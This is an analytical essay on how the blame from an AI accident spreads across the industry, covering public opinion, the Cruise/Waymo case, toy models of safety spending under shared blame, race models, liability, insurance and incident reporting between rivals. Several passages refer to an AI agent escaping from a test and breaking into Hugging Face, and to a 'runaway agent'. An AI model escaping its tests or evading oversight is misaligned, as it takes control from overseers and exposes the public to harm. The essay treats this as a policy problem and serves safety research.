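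### The general decline in opinion of AI

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and it was still 50 percent in 2025. Comparing opinion in late 2026 with opinion a few years earlier would therefore make the Hugging Face break-in seem responsible for a change that had mostly happened before it.

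Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September that the AI companies were in "full panic" because they thought the public disliked AI and despised data centers. Until then, the hostility had centered on issues that have little to do with an agent escaping from a test: lost jobs, faked images and videos, electricity bills and data centers.

An event unrelated to OpenAI's test was closer in time to the bills in Congress. On September 8, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives." His warnings had 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. A senior safety researcher still at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI could kill humanity, and put the chance of that within a decade at over 10 percent.

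Members of Congress from both parties responded within a day. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first." Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses the need to beat China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening." Even Hawley's letter to Altman, the inquiry aimed most directly at OpenAI, cited the warnings from staff at Anthropic, a competitor.

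A poll taken that autumn would have mixed the effects of the break-in with those of Coxon's resignation, job losses, data centers and the campaign for the November elections. To measure spillover from the break-in, a pollster would have had to ask the same question in early July and again in August, before the resignation. Asking about companies by name would also help. If trust in OpenAI had fallen by 10 points and trust in Google by 2, the own-fault view would be close to right, whereas a 10-point fall for both would mean the public had blamed the field.

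The order of events favors the home-politics view of the bills. Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and a halt to new data centers, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, "renewed" his push for a way to shut AI systems down. The break-in and the resignation gave these politicians an audience two months before an election, as thalidomide had for Kefauver. Kefauver's drug bill became law, but Congress has let most technology proposals lapse. ABC News reports that a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years, including on safeguards, and that Congress did little about it.

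### Cruise and Waymo

An earlier failure in a different part of the AI industry can be tracked over a longer period. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

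Most of the loss fell on Cruise, the company at fault. California suspended its permits on October 24. The state's motor vehicle department said the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. It objected in particular to how little Cruise had told officials about the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. In December 2024, General Motors gave up on robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on them.

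Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, ran a similar service on the same streets and kept its permits. In March 2024, five months after the crash, California let it expand to Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Bay Area. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week that May to more than 250,000 a week by April 2025. It also raised $5.6 billion from investors in October 2024.

Public opinion of driverless cars did not worsen after the crash. In yearly surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of drivers who said they were afraid of riding in one was 68 percent in early 2023, 66 percent in early 2024 and 61 percent in early 2025. The jump from 55 percent in 2022 came before the crash.

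Waymo did have some trouble. San Francisco, which had opposed the robotaxi permits before the crash, sued over them in December 2023. A crowd burned one of Waymo's cars the following February. Starting in July 2026, a 2024 California law lets police issue notices to any driverless car company whose vehicles break traffic rules. But these setbacks are small compared with Waymo's growth, and some would probably have happened without the crash.

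It is less certain whether Cruise's collapse helped Waymo. Waymo lost its main competitor in San Francisco, but it had won approval for round-the-clock paid rides there before the crash and was already expanding.

Three features of the Cruise case made it easy to limit the blame to one company. Cruise and Waymo had separate permits, so the state could withdraw one without affecting the other. Passengers could read the company's name on the car, which matters if people are less likely to generalize from one brand to another than from one algorithm to another. Much of the anger was about what Cruise had told officials, which was not evidence about Waymo.

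The leading AI models have some of these features. People know ChatGPT by name, and California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, which is a fault of the company rather than the technology. But the United States doesn't issue permits for AI models, so it can't revoke one developer's. Similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also give people reason to suspect that all the leading systems share a fault. If another company's agents escaped in the same way, lawmakers would find it harder to treat the problem as OpenAI's alone.

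### The fear of an AI Chernobyl

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, leaders of AI companies worried that a single disaster could turn the public against their technology, according to reporting by *The Economist* cited in Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*. Tangermann also quotes Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, who compared the risk to the 1937 *Hindenburg* airship fire, which he said "destroyed global interest in airships."

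Both comparisons overstate the accident's effect, because each technology was already weak and had a substitute. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl. Britain had abandoned its airship program before the *Hindenburg* burned, after the R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people. Airplanes were also about to replace airships on the transatlantic route, and began regular passenger service across the Atlantic in 1939.

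In 2026, companies are spending heavily on AI, and governments think they need it to compete with one another. Customers who stop trusting one AI model have no older technology that does the same things, so most would probably switch to another model. A disaster is therefore unlikely to end the whole industry suddenly. More plausibly, the industry would survive but every company would have to meet stricter rules, as happened to drug companies after 1962.

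Some people in the field expect governments to regulate AI only after a disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has recounted a conversation in which the head of a leading AI company expected it to take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. This is too strong as a general rule, because the European Union, California and New York all passed laws on the most powerful models before any AI disaster, and before the Hugging Face break-in. It may be right about the US Congress, which had not passed a comparable law.

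Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "warning shots" and told senators that next time they might not be so lucky. But a warning can only influence policy if people hear about it. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, worried that companies may never disclose many incidents. Tangermann gives a more serious example from the war with Iran, in which the Pentagon was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude to select targets. After American forces killed more than 160 people at an Iranian elementary school, the military refused to say whether it had used AI to plan the strike. If it had, and nobody found out, the deaths would cause no backlash against any AI company.

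## What shared blame does to the incentive to invest in AI safety

A company loses nothing over an accident that never becomes public. If an accident does become public but most of the backlash falls on competitors, the company loses little and has less reason to pay for safety. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much less.

### Five developers

Suppose five companies develop AI models. Each decides how much to spend on safety, s, in units of, say, $100 million. A company that spends nothing has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident within a year, and spending lowers that chance:

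chance of an accident = 0.10 × e^(−s)

Here e is about 2.718, so each unit of spending removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. An accident costs the five companies a total of 100 in lost customers, new rules and delays. The company that caused it bears a fraction a, its blame share, and the other four split the rest equally. The 100 excludes harm to the public.

A company can't prevent its competitors' accidents, so it minimizes the costs it controls, which are its safety spending and the expected loss from its own accidents:

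s + 100a × 0.10 × e^(−s)

It stops spending when a little more safety would save only as much as it costs. That happens when 10a × e^(−s) = 1, which gives

s = ln(10a) and chance of an accident = 0.01/a

The chance is 1 divided by 100a, the amount the company itself would lose. If that amount is 10 or less, the company spends nothing and the chance stays at 10 percent.

| Blame share | Safety spending per company | Chance of an accident at each company | Chance of at least one accident among the five | Expected yearly cost to all five, including safety |
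|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.30 | 1% | 4.9% | 16.5 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 2% | 9.6% | 18.0 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 5% | 22.6% | 28.5 |
| 10% or less | 0 | 10% | 41% | 50 |

The shared-blame view is simplest when the blame share is 20 percent, because each company then loses 20 whichever of them fails. Together the companies spend about 8 less a year on safety than they would if the company that failed bore the whole loss, and they lose 20 more a year to accidents. Counting both safety spending and accident losses, each company pays an average of 5.69 a year instead of 3.30.

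Promises between companies to be careful don't solve this. The next table shows one company's expected yearly cost when companies share blame equally. A careful company spends enough to reduce its risk to 1 percent, while a careless one has a 5 percent risk.

| | The other four are careful | The other four are careless |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 3.30 | 6.50 |
| The company is careless | 2.49 | 5.69 |

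The company saves 0.81 by being careless, whatever the others do. All five have the same incentive, so they end up at 5.69, although each would prefer 3.30.

### When a competitor's loss counts as a gain

The example so far assumes that developers are indifferent to each other's losses. In a race, they may care a great deal, because a competitor that loses customers or a year of work is easier to beat. Suppose each developer counts half of its average competitor's loss as its own gain. If blame is shared equally, a developer that has an accident loses 20 and so does its average competitor, which leaves the developer with 20 − 10 = 10 at stake. That is too little to justify any safety spending, so each developer runs the full 10 percent risk.

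If the culprit bears 4 and each competitor bears 24, the culprit's loss of competitive position from an accident is 4 − 12 = −8, which is a gain of 8. With this degree of rivalry, a developer gains from an accident whenever its share of the blame is below about 11 percent, and developers spend nothing on safety until that share exceeds 20 percent.

The company at fault has usually lost much more than its competitors. In the week after Fukushima, TEPCO lost about 20 times as much of its value as Japan's other nuclear utilities did. But in 2007, Mattel's sales fell by less than those of the toy market as a whole after 12 recalls.

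If rivals gain from the failure, the effect is the opposite. If the culprit lost 100 and each competitor gained 10, a developer with the same attitude would have 105 at stake and would run a risk of just under 1 percent. So rivalry weakens the incentive to invest in safety if the blame spreads to competitors and strengthens it if they profit.

### Paying for a competitor's safety

Shared blame also gives companies a reason to improve one another's safety. In the earlier case with equal blame and no rivalry, each company runs a 5 percent risk. Cutting one company's risk to 1 percent would cost 1.61. Each of the other four would avoid a 4 percent chance of losing 20, which is worth 0.8. None of them would pay 1.61 alone, but together they would gain 3.2, about twice the cost.

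Three of the four companies could fund the arrangement at 0.54 each, and the fourth would benefit for free. Two could not, because each would have to pay slightly more than 0.8. Rivalry makes the arrangement harder to organize, because avoiding the accident is then worth only half as much to each company.

American nuclear utilities found a cheaper way to do this when they set up peer inspections after Three Mile Island. The calculation assumes that the four companies can tell how risky the fifth is and that the fifth would accept their help. Both conditions are hard for competing AI companies to meet.

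### Why other models give different answers

Researchers disagree about whether competition makes AI less safe, largely because they assume different things about who loses from an accident.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat safety as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if they all cooperated but each does better by not cooperating. They point out that a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same, if it would lose little by cooperating alone, and if it would gain little by taking advantage of the others. It also helps if everyone gains a lot from cooperating, and if everyone loses a lot when nobody does.

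In the five-company example, shared blame doesn't change any one company's decision, although that last condition, which they call "Shared Downside," suggests it should help. If an accident costs each competitor 40 instead of 20, while the culprit still loses 20, being careless still saves a company 0.81, because it suffers from its competitors' accidents whether or not it is careful. The value of an agreement that binds all five does rise, from 2.4 to 5.6 a year for each company.

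Askell and colleagues also argue that cooperation is easier when companies deal with one another repeatedly. A company that saves 0.81 this year by being careless could lose 2.4 in every later year if the others become careless in response. But the others would need to see its safety work to know it had been careless. A company with a 5 percent annual risk of an accident has none in 19 years out of 20, so its record will usually look as clean as a careful company's.

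Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reaches a similar conclusion about what he calls an AI Three Mile Island and adds that good intentions would not remove the danger. If several well-meaning developers each judge whether a powerful model is safe to release, the one that most overestimates its safety releases it. Such a mistake becomes more likely as the number of developers grows.

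*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gets nearly the opposite result by assuming that accidents hurt only the company whose product fails. In the paper, one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency pays for it. A safer agency has lower costs and can take sales from the others, so competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit.

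Tsoy's formulas imply that when five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a cut in one firm's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry, because more than half of the firm's gain comes at its competitors' expense. The model's provider may still invest too little, because its fees don't reflect all the benefits of a safer model. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic accidents, so the result applies to everyday chatbot mistakes, which customers can blame on a particular business, but not to a disaster that turns the public against AI.

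*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes one company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. A weak safety rule that applies only to the second company can make the product less safe, because the first company can stop spending on safety and rely on the second to make up the difference.

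A numerical example using their formulas shows how. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies split equally, and adding x units costs x². Without rules, each company adds 0.5 units, the product's safety reaches 1.0, and each earns 0.75. If a regulator requires the second company to bring the product to 0.9, the first adds nothing and earns 0.9, while the second adds all 0.9 units and earns 0.09. The product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9. But if the regulator requires 0.6 from the first company and 1.2 in the finished product, safety rises to 1.2 and each company earns 0.84. Neither company would have added 0.6 units without knowing that the other had to match it.

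*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a prize for arriving early. In the paper, three AI labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys what all three have, so each lab counts only a third of the risk it adds. A lab that gets ahead is also more likely to win the market.

With these incentives, the labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule for all three labs, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption, not an estimate, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting figure of 25 percent, the prize explains less of the gap.

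Gan tried removing the two causes separately. Without the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent. If the prize remains but each lab counts all the risk it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent. The two causes compound each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the risk gives the advantages of speed three times as much weight relative to that risk. In a race, making the culprit bear the full loss would help a great deal but would not be enough.

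| Model | Who loses from an accident | What else affects safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers with equal blame | Everyone equally | Nothing | Too little safety spending |
| Tsoy | The business whose product failed | Safer businesses win customers | Businesses spend more than would maximize the industry's profit |
| Laufer and colleagues | Nobody directly, though a less safe product earns less | Another company can make up the shortfall | A weak rule for one company can backfire |
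| Gan | Every lab loses everything | The first to arrive is more likely to win the market | Development far too fast |

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a disaster takes away benefits only from the teams that took risks. A careful team still loses ground to a faster one, but it doesn't lose its benefits if the faster team causes a disaster.

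### Races between states

Governments can also care about a rival's losses, often more than companies do. The best-known race model, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, has a term for this called enmity, e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes the expected payoff for each of n competitors as

chance of avoiding disaster × [1/n + (n − 1)/n × (1 − e)]

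If enmity is 0, a competitor is as happy to lose a safe race as to win it, so its payoff depends only on avoiding disaster. If enmity is 1, it gets nothing from a race that somebody else wins. With five competitors, avoiding disaster is then worth a fifth as much to each, so each has more reason to take risks to win.

The political scientists Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe apply the idea to a race between two countries in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In each period, a country can use a new technology or wait to understand it better. If it goes ahead, it can choose the most powerful version or a safer, weaker one. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that harms both countries.

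A close race is sometimes safer than an uneven one. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the lagging country waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. If they are very hostile and one is only somewhat behind, the lagging country cuts corners on safety because it has no other way to win, so the risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and his co-authors compare the lagging country to a runner, who is most tempted to cheat when losing but still in with a chance.

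Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than others. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. But people playing a game have much less to lose than a government, and officials in a country that is behind may be more cautious or more desperate than the participants.

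*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the five-developer example, this corresponds to a country whose stake, after subtracting its rival's loss, is so small that it spends nothing on safety.

### If the accident happens abroad

An accident could also affect one country's politics more than another's. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a single large AI disaster could undermine public trust and stall American innovation. The full version, published by Just Security, adds that the slowdown could let China "leapfrog the United States" in the economic and military uses of AI.

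Suppose a serious AI accident anywhere delays the AI industry by ten months in an open country such as the United States, where voters and courts can obstruct it, and by two months in a closed country. If the closed country counts each month of its rival's delay as half a month's gain, it would come out three months ahead after an accident of its own (5 − 2 = 3), apart from the physical damage.

If this were right, the closed country would have little reason to avoid a backlash, and the open one would have good reason to help its rival prevent accidents. The open country would be like the four developers who gain by paying for the fifth one's safety. The danger would be greater if the closed country were also more likely to have the accident. CNAS (2023) argues that it might be, because China has risked disaster before in its haste to make progress.

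The history of nuclear power supports only part of this. Just Security cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, but Csereklyei found no significant worldwide effect of that accident. Reactor building did fall more in democracies after Chernobyl, but partly because American orders had already ended. Even China, which is not a democracy, paused reactor approvals after Fukushima.

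The assumption that an accident's location doesn't matter is also doubtful. Japan's reactors stood idle for years after Fukushima, while most other countries kept theirs running. After an AI accident in China, American companies would have a strong interest in blaming Chinese carelessness, as Western reactor builders blamed Soviet design after Chernobyl. Some American voters would accept that, and others would conclude that AI is dangerous everywhere. Fear of China already discourages American politicians from slowing AI down, as the Senate hearing in September 2026 showed, and a Chinese accident might not reduce that fear.

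A disaster might not slow AI much even in the country where it happened. In a 2022 LessWrong post, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, the pseudonymous writer lc predicted that a major accident would bring strict regulation. Commenters were less sure. Rob Bensinger thought an early disaster could either delay advanced AI or speed it up. Jackson Wagner expected restrictions to stop the leading projects for a while, but thought others would then start up abroad or in secret.

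The writer replied that moving abroad is harder than it sounds, because a company loses its funding and most of its colleagues. By this account, strict American rules would slow everyone, as American drug regulation slows medical research worldwide, and so would reduce China's advantage. But this argument depends on American researchers being indispensable, which was easier to defend in 2022.

Governments may also react to a shock by giving in. In 2026 Lawfare, a site about national security law, suggested that another sudden jump in ability like that of Anthropic's Mythos model could provoke a crackdown or leave policymakers no option but to accept the new model's place in society. A government that expected to give in would not fear that an accident would make it fall behind.

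Accidents may therefore favor closed countries, but this is unproven. The claim is strongest for countries where a political movement is ready to use a foreign accident and people believe they can do without the technology, as in Germany in 2011. The United States has the beginnings of such a movement against AI, but few American leaders think the country can do without AI.

### Making the culprit pay

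Liability law raises the blame share most directly, because it makes the company at fault pay its victims. Suppose the accident in the example also does 100 of damage to outsiders. A developer that bears 20 of the backlash and none of this damage runs a 5 percent risk. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would have 120 at stake and would cut the risk to about 0.8 percent. The best result for everyone is a risk of 0.5 percent, which the developer would choose if it also counted the 80 that its competitors lose. Courts are unlikely to make it pay for that loss, because a competitor's lost reputation is not an injury in the usual sense.

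How much companies would have to pay is uncertain. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a dispute over whether they should pay whenever their agents cause harm or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law American courts are unlikely to make AI companies pay for harm they were careful to avoid, at least if judges consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out what reasonable precautions are.

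Responsibility may also be divided among the company that made the model, the one that hosts it, the one that built an agent with it and the user. Each has less at stake if the others pay part of the bill, and a company that expects another to bear the cost can do less itself. This is a version of the problem Laufer and colleagues describe. A European directive due in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software.

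A company also can't lose more than it owns. If a developer in the example were worth only 50, it would run a 2 percent risk even if the law made it liable for 120. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Trout examined whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover. He thought giants like Google could, but many startups might not be able to.

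Trout nevertheless concluded that the race for customers is a bigger problem than bankruptcy. He doubted that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He thought a startup that falls behind might lose its investors long before any disaster. His conclusion agrees with Gan's result that the prize for winning causes much of the harm.

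### Insuring one another

Insurance could make a developer pay for its risk every year instead of after a disaster. In the example, an insurer that covered the whole loss of 100 would charge a company 5 a year for a 5 percent risk and 1 for a 1 percent risk. The saving of 4 is more than the 1.61 the extra safety costs, so even a company that could go bankrupt would be careful. This works only if the insurer knows how risky each company is. If it charged everyone the same, a fully insured company would have no financial reason to spend anything on safety.

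Insurance alone did not prevent Three Mile Island. Trout notes that before the accident, a commercial insurer covered American nuclear operators against claims from the public. Since 1975, the Price-Anderson Act had made operators partly responsible for the cost of one another's accidents, but they formed no effective safety body until one of them had an accident and they began paying premiums in advance.

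The nuclear utilities then set up INPO and a mutual insurer, which is owned by its customers and bases its premiums partly on INPO's inspections. Trout recommends something similar for AI, with the law requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual. The companies would pay for each other's failures, so they would have a reason to inspect one another, and the insurer could fund safety research that no single company would.

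There are reasons for caution. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although it did not pay for the research. Insurers set nuclear premiums using decades of operating records, but there is no useful record of AI catastrophes. A mutual also works only if its members let inspectors see how they build their models, which competing companies have been reluctant to do.

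### Sharing safety research

Like a competitor's caution, safety research benefits every company but only one pays for it. Suppose a discovery halves every company's accident risk at each level of safety spending. If the companies share blame equally, each could stop spending on safety and still run a 5 percent risk, saving 0.69. The discovery is worth 3.5 to the five companies together, but none would pay more than 0.69 for it.

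Relying on research also has a weakness. In the example, the risk stays at 5 percent after the discovery because the companies use it to cut costs. Stafford and his co-authors find something similar between countries. Making a dangerous technology a little safer can increase the total risk if it encourages a country to use a more powerful version, although large enough improvements always help.

Gan finds that when labs are required to invest more in safety, they offset part of the benefit by going faster. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, labs would raise the share that goes into capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common rule on speed. Gan also expects the White House commitment of September 2026 not to slow the race, because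 it provides for safety audits but leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

By contrast, Gan calculates that if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more powerful, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs would keep some results private, and foreign rivals could read the rest.

Countries could instead make the kind of agreement described in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), in which the leading country shares technical discoveries and the one behind agrees not to pursue a particular technology. Each country has its own reasons to keep the agreement. But when being ahead is very valuable, the agreement can prevent a race only if the gap between the countries falls within a certain range.

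### Reporting accidents to rivals

Rivals could also tell one another about accidents. After a summit with China in September 2026, the US government announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, according to Axios. A warning could keep a government from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack. It could also help foreign developers check whether their systems have the same flaw, and help voters tell the company at fault from the others.

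A country that reports an AI accident bears the embarrassment. If blame is shared, the news hurts its own companies as well as its rival's, and if only the country responsible is blamed, the report gives the rival an advantage. A government under pressure may therefore prefer to say nothing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

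A channel for sharing information would work better if it carried the causes of accidents and left out how powerful each side's systems are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information about a rival's abilities can reduce or increase the danger. Countries that discover they are far apart in ability compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. On balance, openness makes the race in their model safer, except when a small lead is enough to decide the winner, as some people expect with AI.

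Companies have shared information about security threats while competing. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an Oman Observer opinion piece by a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, describes a program in which technology companies, AI labs and officials exchanged such information and planned their defenses. It calls the program imperfect and hard, but presents it as proof that fierce competitors will cooperate if a government brings them together. Just Security similarly proposed a central American system for reporting AI incidents, so that lawmakers could write rules for particular faults instead of restricting the whole industry.

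No government can bring the United States and China together in the same way, so each would have to trust the other's reports. Foreign instruments can detect radiation from a nuclear accident, as Sweden's did after Chernobyl, but they could not detect an AI agent that escapes from a test and is caught within the same company.
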